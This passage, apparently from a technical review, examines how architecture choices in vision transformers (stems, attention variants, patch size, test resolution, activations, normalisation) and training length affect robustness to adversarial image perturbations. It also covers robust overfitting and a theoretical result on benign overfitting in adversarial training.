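AutoAttack contains nothing specific to transformers, and attacks that use ordinary gradients may underuse attention. The derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its softmax input score is a(1 − a). This is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.99, so a token that already gets nearly all the attention passes back very little gradient through its weight. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) observes this in pre-trained transformers, where far more gradient flows through the values than through the attention weights. Standard attacks therefore alter the content of the tokens with little effect on where the network attends.

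The paper's remedy, Attention-Fool, adds loss terms that act directly on the attention weights. It made attacks on ViT and DeiT more successful, but these networks had only ordinary training, and the paper concentrates on adversarial patches, where the attacker may change a small area of the image by any amount. The results therefore don't show whether such losses would lower the AutoAttack accuracy of adversarially trained transformers. Mahmood and colleagues looked for gradient masking in attention layers using BPDA, an attack that replaces unhelpful gradients with approximations, but they also studied ordinarily trained networks. It would be useful to test robust transformers with an attack on attention within the usual ℓ∞ budget as well.

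### The cost and limits of AutoAttack

Testing can take a substantial fraction of the time that training takes. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one H100 graphics processor to test a single large Swin network on 1,000 images. At that rate, the 5,000 ImageNet images used by the RobustBench leaderboard would take 27 hours.

Researchers save time by leaving out attacks or images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Omitting FAB is reasonable for robust networks, because FAB fooled XCiT on only one image in 5,000. Using fewer images makes the measured accuracy less precise. A robust accuracy near 45% has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 points with 5,000 images and about ±3 points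 with 1,000. Comparing two networks on the same images is somewhat more precise, but a half-point gap is still weak evidence that one is more robust.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) prefers a mix of FGSM and PGD to AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinarily trained networks to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. This is not a problem for adversarially trained networks, and the low figures for the others are correct. The paper also cites Lorenz and colleagues, who found that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detection matters for a system that screens its inputs, but robust accuracy measures whether the classifier still gets the altered image right. The dependence on resolution is a better reason for caution when comparing results from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

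Wang and colleagues object that robust accuracy describes robustness only under the norm and budget used in the test. They instead measure how well the edges in an image line up with the edges in the network's input gradient, because they hypothesize that robust networks are most sensitive where the image has real structure. Their method needs one gradient per image and ranked 14 classifiers in 18 seconds. It ordered about 84% of model pairs the same way as attack-based testing, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues propose using it to sort a large collection of models before a full test. It is accurate enough for that, but too coarse to separate two training recipes that differ by a point or two.

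## Which parts of the architecture affect robustness?

Architectures are hard to compare because each has a training recipe that suits it. Debenedetti and colleagues found on ImageNet that DeiT-S was four points more robust than XCiT-S12 with the canonical recipe but about four points less robust with the light one. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change only one part of a network and repeat the comparison under several recipes. Such evidence exists for the stem and, to a lesser degree, for attention.

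### The stem

With a PatchStem, each pixel affects only one token before the first transformer block. The ConvStem reaches the same 14-by-14 grid through four 3-by-3 convolutions. Each moves two positions at a time (a stride of 2), so the grid shrinks from 224 positions per side to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14. Layer normalisation and GELU, a smooth activation function, follow each convolution. In ViT-S, the four convolutions output 48, 96, 192 and 384 channels. Each final token depends on a window 31 pixels wide, and neighbouring windows start 16 pixels apart, so neighbouring tokens share almost half of their pixels.

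Singh and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet with each kind of stem. ConvNeXt-T normally starts from 4-by-4 patches, so its ConvStem has only two convolutions. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with the PatchStem first and the ConvStem second.

| Training | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 50 epochs | 31.8 / 34.4 | 31.7 / 33.5 | 37.1 / 37.6 |
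| Clean pre-training, 50 epochs | 39.1 / 44.3 | 38.9 / 41.8 | 41.6 / 42.2 |
| Clean pre-training, heavy augmentation, 300 epochs | 44.0 / 48.1 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 48.6 / 49.5 |

The ConvStem raised ViT-S's robust accuracy by 2.6, 5.2 and 4.1 points in three cases, and clean accuracy also rose in each. It required 8% more computation and 3% more weights. Larger transformers generally gained less, with increases of 1.6 points for ViT-M, a size between small and base, and 2.6 for ViT-B, both after 50 epochs.

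In the pre-trained comparisons, the ConvStem networks had a slight advantage because they received up to 100 extra epochs of ordinary training, but this accounts for little of the gain. ViT-S still gained 2.6 points when trained from random weights, without that advantage. When Singh and colleagues skipped the extra training and put a randomly initialised ConvStem in front of pre-trained blocks, robust accuracy still rose from 39.2% to 43.3%. Before adversarial training, the ConvStem networks also had clean accuracy up to about a point below that of the PatchStem versions, so the extra epochs had not produced better starting networks.

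The benefit seems to depend on patch size more than on attention. Isotropic ConvNeXt has 16-by-16 patches and no attention, and it gained between 1.7 and 3.6 points. ConvNeXt-T, with its smaller patches, gained a point at most, and its larger versions gained 0.1 points or less. InternImage, another network that shrinks its grid in stages, comes with a ConvStem, and replacing it with a PatchStem left robust accuracy at 47.0%. (Against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks the stem matters more widely.)

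### Why the ConvStem might help

Overlap may explain why the choice of stem affects robustness. A PatchStem's patches don't overlap, so an edge or an eye can be split between two patches, and the network has to recombine it later. But Singh and colleagues also tried several other stems on ViT-S, all of which overlap. They started each stem from random weights and used pre-trained weights for the rest of the network.

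| Stem of ViT-S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchStem | 65.1% | 39.2% |
| Four convolutions, stride 2, widths 48, 96, 192, 384 | 68.0% | 43.3% |
| Four convolutions, stride 2, widths 48, 48, 48, 384 | 64.8% | 41.1% |
| Two 7-by-7 convolutions, stride 4 | 64.5% | 40.3% |
| Four convolutions, strides 4, 2, 2, 1 | 64.7% | 40.4% |
| Four convolutions, strides 4, 4, 1, 1 | 64.6% | 39.3% |

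The last stem has four layers and overlapping patches, yet it gained only 0.1 points. Enlarging ConvNeXt-T's filters from 4 by 4 to 7 by 7 while keeping the stride at 4 also made the patches overlap and changed robust accuracy by 0.1 points, so overlap alone is not enough. Extra computation doesn't explain the results either, because the last stem needs more of it than the stem with widths 48, 48, 48 and 384, which gained 1.9 points. The most successful stem differs in that it shrinks the grid gradually while adding channels.

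Filter size might also matter. If a filter has weights w, an attacker with budget ε can change its output by at most

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|\ \le\ \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\|w\|_2 .$$

A 16-by-16 patch in three colours has n = 768 values and a 3-by-3 filter has 27, so at equal weight norm the limit is about five times higher for the patch. On ViT-S, stems that begin with 7-by-7 filters (n = 147) did worse than those that begin with 3-by-3 filters, which is consistent with their higher limit. On ConvNeXt-T, the 7-by-7 stems did better, 47.6% against 46.2%, so filter size can't be the whole explanation.

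A third possibility is that the ConvStem makes training easier. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ConvStem made ordinary training more stable and less sensitive to the optimiser. They also report that the differences between ConvNeXt stems nearly disappeared when adversarial training started from a network already trained with its new stem, so part of the ranking above may only reflect how quickly each stem learns. Easier training probably doesn't fully explain the ConvStem's advantage in ViT-S, though, since a 4.1-point advantage remained after 300 epochs.

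### Attention itself

Comparing isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ViT-S is also a fairly clean test of whether attention affects robustness. The two networks have the same layout and nearly the same number of weights, but ConvNeXt-S replaces attention with depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. With a PatchStem, they are within 0.2 points of each other in every row of the first table, so the replacement made no measurable difference.

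With a ConvStem, ViT-S leads by 0.9 points when trained from random weights and by more than 2 points in the other two rows. Perhaps attention is more useful when the tokens already encode local structure well, but nobody has tested this directly, and the two networks' pre-trained weights came from different sources.

PoolFormer-M12 replaces attention with average pooling, which has no learned weights. In Debenedetti and colleagues' runs, it was 1.4 points more robust than DeiT-S with the canonical recipe and 3.2 points less robust when both used light augmentation. The comparison is looser because PoolFormer also shrinks its grid in stages and needed a smaller weight decay. Still, a network can evidently become about as robust as a plain transformer without attention.

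### XCiT and its convolutions

Debenedetti and colleagues chose XCiT for most of their work after comparing three designs on ImageNet-100. They used the canonical recipe and tested only with APGD-CE, which usually gives slightly higher robust accuracy than full AutoAttack.

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 62.52% | 33.32% |
| CaiT-S12 | 25 million | 70.20% | 35.84% |
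| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 85.06% | 54.80% |

CaiT changes DeiT in two ways. It adds LayerScale, a learned factor for each channel that multiplies the correction from attention or the MLP before the block adds it to its input. It also keeps the class token out of the main blocks and introduces it in two final blocks, where it reads from the patch tokens and leaves them unchanged. XCiT keeps both changes and replaces ordinary attention with cross-covariance attention,

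$$\mathrm{XCA}(Q,K,V)=V\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat K^{\top}\hat Q}{\tau}\right),$$

where K̂ and Q̂ are the keys and queries scaled to unit length and τ is a learned temperature. Because the softmax weights relate channels instead of tokens, the cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens and not to its square.

Debenedetti and colleagues credit cross-covariance attention with the 19-point jump from CaiT to XCiT. But XCiT also has a ConvStem of four 3-by-3 convolutions, and two more 3-by-3 depthwise convolutions in every block. It needs the depthwise convolutions because cross-covariance attention applies the same channel weights to every patch, so patches influence one another only through those shared weights. Only the convolutions pass information directly between neighbouring patches. The comparison changes the attention, the stem and the blocks together, and no run separates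 their effects.

Most of the gap also seems to come from the small dataset. DeiT-S had 62.52% clean accuracy on 100 classes, below the 66.30% it reached on all 1,000 classes with the same recipe. The 100-class problem should be much easier, so DeiT-S must have learned poorly from a tenth of the images. XCiT, whose convolutions build in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, did not have this problem. On the full ImageNet, its lead under the light recipe was 3.9 points. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a ConvStem alone gave ViT-S 2.6 points when training started from random weights, so the stem could account for about two thirds of that lead. This estimate is rough because the two groups trained differently, but it leaves little of the lead for cross-covariance attention to explain. The ViT-S with a ConvStem that Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs after clean pre-training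 was more robust than XCiT-S12, at 44.3% against 41.78%.

The training recipe matters about as much as any of these design changes. On ImageNet-100, tuning it raised the robust accuracy of XCiT-N12 by 11.5 points, but Debenedetti and colleagues did not tune it for DeiT-S or CaiT.

### Swin's windows and hierarchy

Mo and colleagues trained plain vision transformers, ConViT and Swin, which uses windowed attention and a token grid that shrinks in deeper layers. The figures below come from runs that used both of their warm-up methods, ARD and PRM, because ConViT's training stalled on CIFAR-10 without them.

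| Network | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, robust |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 48.34% | 65.80% |
| ConViT-S | 48.85% | 67.60% |
| Swin-Ti | 45.31% | 74.20% |
| ViT-B | 50.03% | 69.60% |
| ConViT-B | 49.33% | 70.60% |
| Swin-B | 47.50% | 76.20% |

Swin-Ti, which is close in size to DeiT-S, was 8.4 points more robust than DeiT-S on Imagenette but 3.0 points less robust on CIFAR-10. The differences between Swin-B and ViT-B were similar. ConViT stayed within two points of the plain transformers on both datasets.

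Mo and colleagues conjecture that Swin's design relies on high-resolution images containing objects of many sizes, which 32-pixel images don't provide. The grid sizes make this plausible. On a 224-pixel image, Swin starts with four-pixel patches, and its grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 28, 14 and 7 per side. With the same patches on a 32-pixel image, the grid would shrink from 8 by 8 to 4 and 2 per side, then to a single token, which would have no other tokens to attend to. Smaller patches would avoid this but would no longer match the scale used in pre-training. Swin's lead on Imagenette may also come partly from its starting weights, because they were pre-trained on ImageNet, which includes Imagenette's ten classes, and Swin is the better classifier in ordinary training.

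On large images, any advantage of windows and hierarchy is probably small once the plain transformer has a good stem and recipe. Singh and colleagues list two full-ImageNet networks from EasyRobust, a public library of robust models, that were trained with the same number of epochs and attack steps. The Swin-B reached 48.10% robust accuracy and the ViT-B 43.02%, but Singh and colleagues' own ViT-B reached 50.02% after clean pre-training and only 50 epochs. The best Swin-B in their comparison, from Liu and colleagues, reached 56.16%, while Singh and colleagues' best ViT-B with a ConvStem reached 54.66%. However, the Swin-B trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps (1,200 passes per image), and the ViT-B for 250 epochs with two steps (750 passes).

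### Patch size

Halving the patch size quadruples the number of patches.

| Image size | Patch size | Patch tokens | Pixel values per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 16 | 196 | 768 |
| 32 by 32 | 16 | 4 | 768 |
| 32 by 32 | 4 | 64 | 48 |
| 32 by 32 | 2 | 256 | 12 |

A transformer designed for ImageNet would cut a CIFAR-10 image into only four patches, so it has to be adapted before fine-tuning. Mo and colleagues shrank the pre-trained filters of the PatchStem from 16 by 16 to 4 by 4. Debenedetti and colleagues kept XCiT's four convolutions and set the stride of the first two to 1, which also gives 4-by-4-pixel patches but doesn't change the filters.

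In the Lion experiments, Wu, Song and colleagues used two-pixel patches, which require about four times as much computation per pass through ViT-B as four-pixel patches. Their network was far more robust on CIFAR-10 than that of Mo and colleagues, but the data, optimiser and loss also differed. Smaller patches improve ordinary accuracy and, given the bound on a filter's output, might also help against attacks. None of these studies tests this by training the same transformer with both patch sizes on the same data.

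### Resolution at test time

Singh and colleagues trained networks on 224-pixel images and tested them at resolutions from 192 to 384 pixels without further training. For the transformers, they interpolated the position vectors to fit the larger grid. All networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. ViT-S with a ConvStem gained 1.2 points at 288, ViT-B with a ConvStem gained 1.1 at 256, and ViT-S with a PatchStem gained only 0.2.

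This is surprising because an attacker can change more values at a higher resolution, each by up to ε. A 288×288 image has 248,832 values, 65% more than a 224×224 one. Singh and colleagues report their most detailed results for ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem.

| Budget | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
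| 2/255 | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Most of the gain from testing at a higher resolution comes from better clean accuracy. The network classifies more images correctly before the attack and loses about the same proportion of them to it. At 4/255, the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack is 73.9% at 224 pixels, 74.5% at 256 and 73.6% at 288. Ordinary networks also do better slightly above their training resolution. The usual explanation is that random cropping and rescaling make objects look larger in training than in testing, and a higher test resolution corrects for this.

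The attacker's advantage first appears at 8/255, where the surviving share falls from 40.1% at 224 pixels to 36.1% at 320, and robust accuracy falls with it. A modest increase in test resolution is an easy way to gain about a point at the usual budget, if the extra computation is acceptable. Robust accuracies measured at different resolutions therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Activation functions

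ReLU, the usual activation in older convolutional networks, returns max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU returns x multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and its slope changes gradually. Debenedetti and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues, who found that smooth activations made adversarially trained convolutional networks more robust. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the inner maximisation being easier in a smooth network. A gradient computed at one point stays accurate farther from that point, so a short attack comes closer to the maximum.

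It is uncertain how much GELU affects robustness compared with ReLU. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a GELU ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues had 35.54% robust accuracy and a ReLU ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues had 33.18%, even though the ReLU network was trained against a stronger attack, with three steps instead of one. The networks come from different groups, so the activation is not the only difference. But at 8/255, a GELU ResNet-50 that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with Bai's settings was less robust than Salman's ReLU network.

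The choice of activation function matters less in practice for transformers, because ViT, DeiT and XCiT all use GELU already. It matters mainly in comparisons with older convolutional networks, where the effect of a different activation can be mistaken for a difference between attention and convolution.

### Layer normalisation

For a token z whose values have mean μ and spread σ, the formula for layer normalisation is

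$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}}+b,$$

where γ and b are learned and κ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A token with a small spread therefore passes on a magnified perturbation. If σ is 0.1, a change of 0.01 in one value becomes a change of about 0.1 before γ applies. The attacker can also alter μ and σ themselves, unlike the stored averages of batch normalisation. On the other hand, layer normalisation keeps the size of the input to each attention layer under control, and it needs no batch statistics that mix clean and attacked images.

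It isn't clear which of these effects is larger. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation and is much more robust than a ResNet of similar size, but it also has a different stem, larger filters and a different activation. None of the experiments above changes the normalisation alone, so they don't show whether layer normalisation makes transformers more or less robust.

### Limiting what attention can amplify

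Some researchers have tried to make attention less sensitive by design. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, start from the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a layer's output and the change in its input, for inputs close to a given image. For an attention layer with N tokens and input X₀ they prove that this constant is at most

$$N(N+1)\big(\|X_0\|_F+\delta_0\big)^2\Big[\|W^V\|_2\|W^Q\|_2\|W^K\|_2+\|W^V\|_2\Big],$$

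where δ₀ is the size of the neighbourhood and the W are the matrices that produce values, queries and keys. The norm ‖W‖₂ is a matrix's largest singular value. SpecFormer therefore adds a penalty on the square of this value, for each of the three matrices, to the training loss. It estimates the singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction of greatest stretch. This is much cheaper than a full decomposition.

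The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything. In ViT-B, layer normalisation gives each of the 197 tokens a squared length of about 768 if γ is 1. The factor in front of the bracket is then about 5.9 billion, even before counting any stretching by the matrices. In a standard transformer block, halving all three matrices and doubling γ and b in the preceding normalisation also cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the layer's output. Training may not do this, but a small penalty doesn't prove that the layer has become less sensitive. Yan and colleagues' optimiser study gives another reason for doubt, because the norms of weight matrices did not track robustness in its measurements.

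Hu and colleagues tested SpecFormer against several attacks, including AutoAttack, the strongest. With adversarial training, SpecFormer beat the best competing method by 1.69 points under CW (PGD with a different loss), 1.26 under PGD and 0.50 under AutoAttack. With ordinary training, the gains were 8.96 points under FGSM, 3.49 under PGD and 2.36 under AutoAttack. In both settings the gain was smallest under AutoAttack, so some of the gain under the weaker attacks was probably not real robustness. The 0.50-point gain is also small compared with the four points that a ConvStem gave ViT-S. The better reason to try SpecFormer may be its reported gain in clean accuracy, which averaged 3.06 points with adversarial training.

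Other designs spread attention over more tokens. This should protect better against changes to a small area than against the ℓ∞ attacks considered here. *PatchGuard* (2025) argues that attention concentrated on a few tokens is easier to attack. The output for token i is a weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ of the tokens' values. If the attacker changes one value by r, the output changes by aᵢⱼr, which is nearly r when attention is concentrated on that token and only r/N when it is spread evenly over N tokens. But an ℓ∞ attacker can change every patch. If all the values change by the same r, the output changes by r however attention is distributed, because the weights add up to 1.

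*PatchGuard* supports its argument with brain scans, sorted into five groups by how widely ViT-B's attention spreads. Vulnerability fell as attention spread, in both an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. This is a correlation, and the groups of images may differ in other ways. The task is also anomaly detection, which standard AutoAttack doesn't fit because its DLR loss compares the scores of at least three classes.

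*QUEST* (2026) proposes "query-modulated spherical attention" and reports that it covers the relevant parts of an object more evenly. A tiny ViT with this attention was more robust than one with standard attention under FGSM, PGD, SPSA (a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries) and an attack listed as "Auto", presumably AutoAttack. An older design, Elliptical attention, is also robust, but its clean accuracy is about a point lower. Combining it with QUEST improved its robustness further. The clean accuracies, around 72%, are typical of ordinary training for a network this small. Ordinarily trained networks have almost no robustness at the usual attack budgets, so we can't tell from these results whether the advantage would remain after adversarial training.

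Earlier robust designs have less evidence to support them. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the Robust Vision Transformer was tested with FGSM and five-step PGD but not with AutoAttack. Hu and colleagues describe fully attentional networks as a design evaluated on naturally corrupted images, and three other transformers with bounded attention (L2Former, LNFormer and LipsFormer) as work on stability that did not address robustness. To make a transformer more robust now, replacing the PatchStem is a much safer choice than replacing the attention.

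## Does longer training help, or does the model overfit?

In ordinary training, it is usually safe to train for as long as possible because test accuracy tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training images. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This pattern, called robust overfitting, is well documented in convolutional networks, but the evidence on transformers is thinner and seems contradictory.

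### The pattern in convolutional networks

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained convolutional networks on several datasets well past the point of peak robustness. The table compares robustness under PGD at the best checkpoint with the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, at best checkpoint | Clean, final |
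|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut and then fell 8.2 points. Clean accuracy rose by half a point over the same period, so anyone who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. Robust overfitting shows up only on images that the network has not trained on, unlike catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack on the training images exposes.

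The ImageNet result needs more caution. When Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, its robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3% and then fell sharply. The final robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Clean accuracy also fell by 13.5 points, which it did not do on CIFAR-10. Some of the decline may therefore come from unstable training.

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. With a linear or cosine decay, robust accuracy still peaked and then fell, and the peak was lower than with sudden cuts to the learning rate. Larger networks overfitted too, although their best checkpoints were more robust than those of smaller ones.

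### Early stopping and weight averaging

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The checkpoint they chose for PreActResNet-18 had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 points below the best checkpoint of the run.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over plain adversarial training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% on the same architecture under the same 20-step attack. The TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

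They then tried other remedies on PreActResNet-18, each at its best setting.

| Remedy | Robust, best | Robust, final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ2 weight penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanks out a square of the image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

With Cutout or MixUp, robust accuracy declined only slightly by the end of training, but its peak barely rose. Only the extra images raised the peak substantially. With those images, robust accuracy ended low more because of large swings between epochs than a steady decline, so training still needs early stopping.

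Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and moves it a little towards the current weights θ after every step:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow m\,\bar\theta+(1-m)\,\theta.$$

Testing uses the averaged network, which smooths out swings between training steps. Its weights lag behind the current ones, so late overfitting affects it more slowly. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which weight averaging helped on small datasets, and Mo and colleagues note that methods such as MixUp improved the robustness of convolutional networks only with weight averaging.

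On ImageNet, however, Singh and colleagues found that weight averaging had little or no effect on robustness. They give the decay m as 0.9999 in one place and 0.999 in another, so the average covered either about eleven epochs or about one. Their learning rate also fell almost to zero by the end of training, so the weights barely changed and there was little variation left to average out.

### Conflicting results on transformers

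Mo and colleagues extended training from 40 to 80 epochs and found that neither ViT-B nor Swin-B became more robust. If anything, the longer runs ended slightly worse. They conclude that transformers do not need longer adversarial training. Singh and colleagues dispute this, because all six of their small networks improved when trained for 300 epochs instead of 50.

| Network, heavy augmentation | Clean, 50 → 300 epochs | Robust, 50 → 300 epochs | Robust gain |
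|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 65.2% → 69.2% | 39.2% → 44.0% | 4.8 points |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 69.9% → 72.5% | 44.0% → 48.1% | 4.1 points |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 64.5% → 69.0% | 38.5% → 44.2% | 5.7 points |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 69.5% → 70.2% | 42.1% → 45.9% | 3.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 71.0% → 72.4% | 46.5% → 48.6% | 2.1 points |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 69.1% → 72.7% | 47.5% → 49.5% | 2.0 points |

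Longer training helped the larger ViT-B less than ViT-S. With a ConvStem, ViT-B's robust accuracy rose from 52.58% at 50 epochs to 54.66% at 250, a gain of 2.1 points for five times the computation. Training ViT-S with six times the computation improved its robust accuracy about as much as adding a ConvStem, which increases computation by only 8%.

Both groups started from clean ImageNet weights, so pre-training can't explain the disagreement. Nearly everything else differed.

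| | Mo and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10 and Imagenette | ImageNet |
| Increase in training length | Twofold | Sixfold |
| Augmentation | Crops and flips | Heavy |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW |
| Learning rate | Constant until the last few epochs | Warm-up, then cosine decay |
| Training attack | Ten steps at 8/255 | Two steps at 4/255 |
| Evidence reported | Curves under 20-step PGD | AutoAttack on the best checkpoint |

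### Dataset size, augmentation or schedule?

Dataset size may explain why some models overfit and others don't. ViT-B has about 1,700 weights for every CIFAR-10 training image, while ViT-S has about 17 for every ImageNet image, so ViT-B should memorise its training set far more easily. Rice's experiments, where extra images helped, support this explanation, as does the poor result of XCiT-S12 after 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 from random weights. But a large dataset doesn't always prevent overfitting. Rice's ResNet-50 has about 20 weights per ImageNet image, close to the ratio for ViT-S, and its robust accuracy still fell.

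Heavy augmentation probably matters as well, because it makes the task harder to learn. It had barely helped ViT-S after 50 epochs, but with longer training clean and robust accuracy both rose by four points or more, as one would expect if the network was still underfitting. ConvNeXt-T had already benefited from augmentation by epoch 50, and it gained less from longer training. The paper reports no 300-epoch run with crops alone, so we can't tell how much a ViT would gain from longer training without heavy augmentation.

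Mo's experiment is a weak test of longer training because of its learning-rate schedule. The rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 36 of 40 in the short run and epoch 75 of 80 in the long one, so the longer run added almost no training at lower rates. By contrast, Singh's cosine schedule spent 20 epochs below half the peak rate in the shorter run and 140 in the longer one. Mo also cut the rate too late to leave much time for the decline in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues saw after their first cut, so the experiment doesn't show that transformers resist robust overfitting either.

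Singh's experiment has a different limitation. They selected the most robust checkpoint using 4,000 held-out images, so if robust accuracy peaked at epoch 200 and then fell, their tables would show only the peak. The best checkpoint of the long run beat that of the short one, so the gains are real, but they don't rule out overfitting near the end of training.

Dataset size and augmentation together are the most likely explanation, and the schedule probably exaggerated the contrast. When fine-tuning on a small dataset with light augmentation, there is little reason to go beyond 40 epochs at a high learning rate. On ImageNet with heavy augmentation, a small transformer should train for longer if enough compute is available. In both cases it is worth regularly attacking a held-out set of images, which takes little compute and reveals any decline in robustness.

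### When overfitting might be harmless

Fitting the training images perfectly doesn't always harm accuracy on new ones. Theorists call this benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that it can occur in adversarial training of a much simplified transformer. (They are a different group from the one behind TRADES.)

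Their artificial images have M patches, each a vector of d numbers, and belong to one of two classes. The first patch is the signal, which is always the vector μ₊ in one class and μ₋ in the other. The two vectors have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles. Every other patch is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at right angles to both signals. A noise patch has a typical length of σ√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

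$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

The network has a single attention layer and a fixed output vector w:

$$f(X)=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\big(x_l^{\top}W_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}\big)\,XW_V\,w.$$

The model averages the attention output over all patches, and the sign of the result is the predicted class. Training changes only the query, key and value matrices. The attacker can move each patch by up to τ in ℓ2 (straight-line) distance.

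The theorem has two main conditions. With N training images, N·SNR² must exceed some constant, so halving the signal-to-noise ratio requires four times as many images. The budget τ must also be at most about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the queries and keys. If both hold, and the network is wide enough, then with high probability training brings the robust training loss below any chosen small target, while the errors on new images satisfy

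$$\text{clean error}\le e^{-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2},\qquad \text{robust error}\le e^{-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\tau/\|\mu\|_2)^2}$$

for some constant C. Attention makes this possible by gradually concentrating on the signal patch. The more attention that patch gets, the more the value matrix aligns with the signal, which in turn strengthens the attention.

Somewhat larger perturbation budgets stop this feedback, so attention stays almost uniform and the network behaves like a linear model. Overfitting can still be benign, but only with a higher N·SNR² and about M times as many training steps. Once the budget τ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

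These limits leave out constants that matter in practice. The two signals are √2‖μ‖ apart, so an attacker with τ = 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to the midpoint between them. Images of the two classes then look the same, and any classifier gets at least half of them wrong. The limit is much tighter when attention is uniform, because the attacker can push all M patches in the same direction. The averaged output changes sign once τ exceeds ‖μ‖/(√2M). This threshold is 0.35‖μ‖ for two patches and 0.0036‖μ‖ for the 196 patches of ViT-B.

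### The experiments and the distance to ViT-B

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 2 to 22 training images of 16 patches each. The boundary between high and low test accuracy was close to the predicted one, where N·SNR² is constant. They also trained on two-patch images at three perturbation budgets, τ. At τ = 0.02‖μ‖, attention concentrated on the signal patch. At 0.1‖μ‖, the training loss still fell to zero, but attention stayed spread out. At 0.5‖μ‖, the loss did not fall. They link this failure to their result for τ ≥ ‖μ‖, but 0.5‖μ‖ is half the smallest budget that result covers. The 0.35‖μ‖ limit for uniform attention explains the failure better.

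They then added noise to images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet). Test accuracy rose with the number of images and the signal-to-noise ratio. The same was true of a pre-trained ViT-B in which they trained only the last layer's attention matrices. These results only weakly support the theorem, because almost any classifier does better with more and cleaner data.

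The theorem's assumptions are far from a real ViT-B trained on ImageNet.

| | Theorem | ViT-B on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 1,000 |
| Signal | One patch, identical throughout a class | Objects that vary and span many patches |
| Network | One attention layer | 12 blocks with MLPs, layer normalisation and residual connections |
| Patches | A fixed, small number | 196 |
| Vector length d | Must grow faster than N² | 768, with N = 1.28 million |
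| Training attack | Exact worst case | One to three gradient steps |
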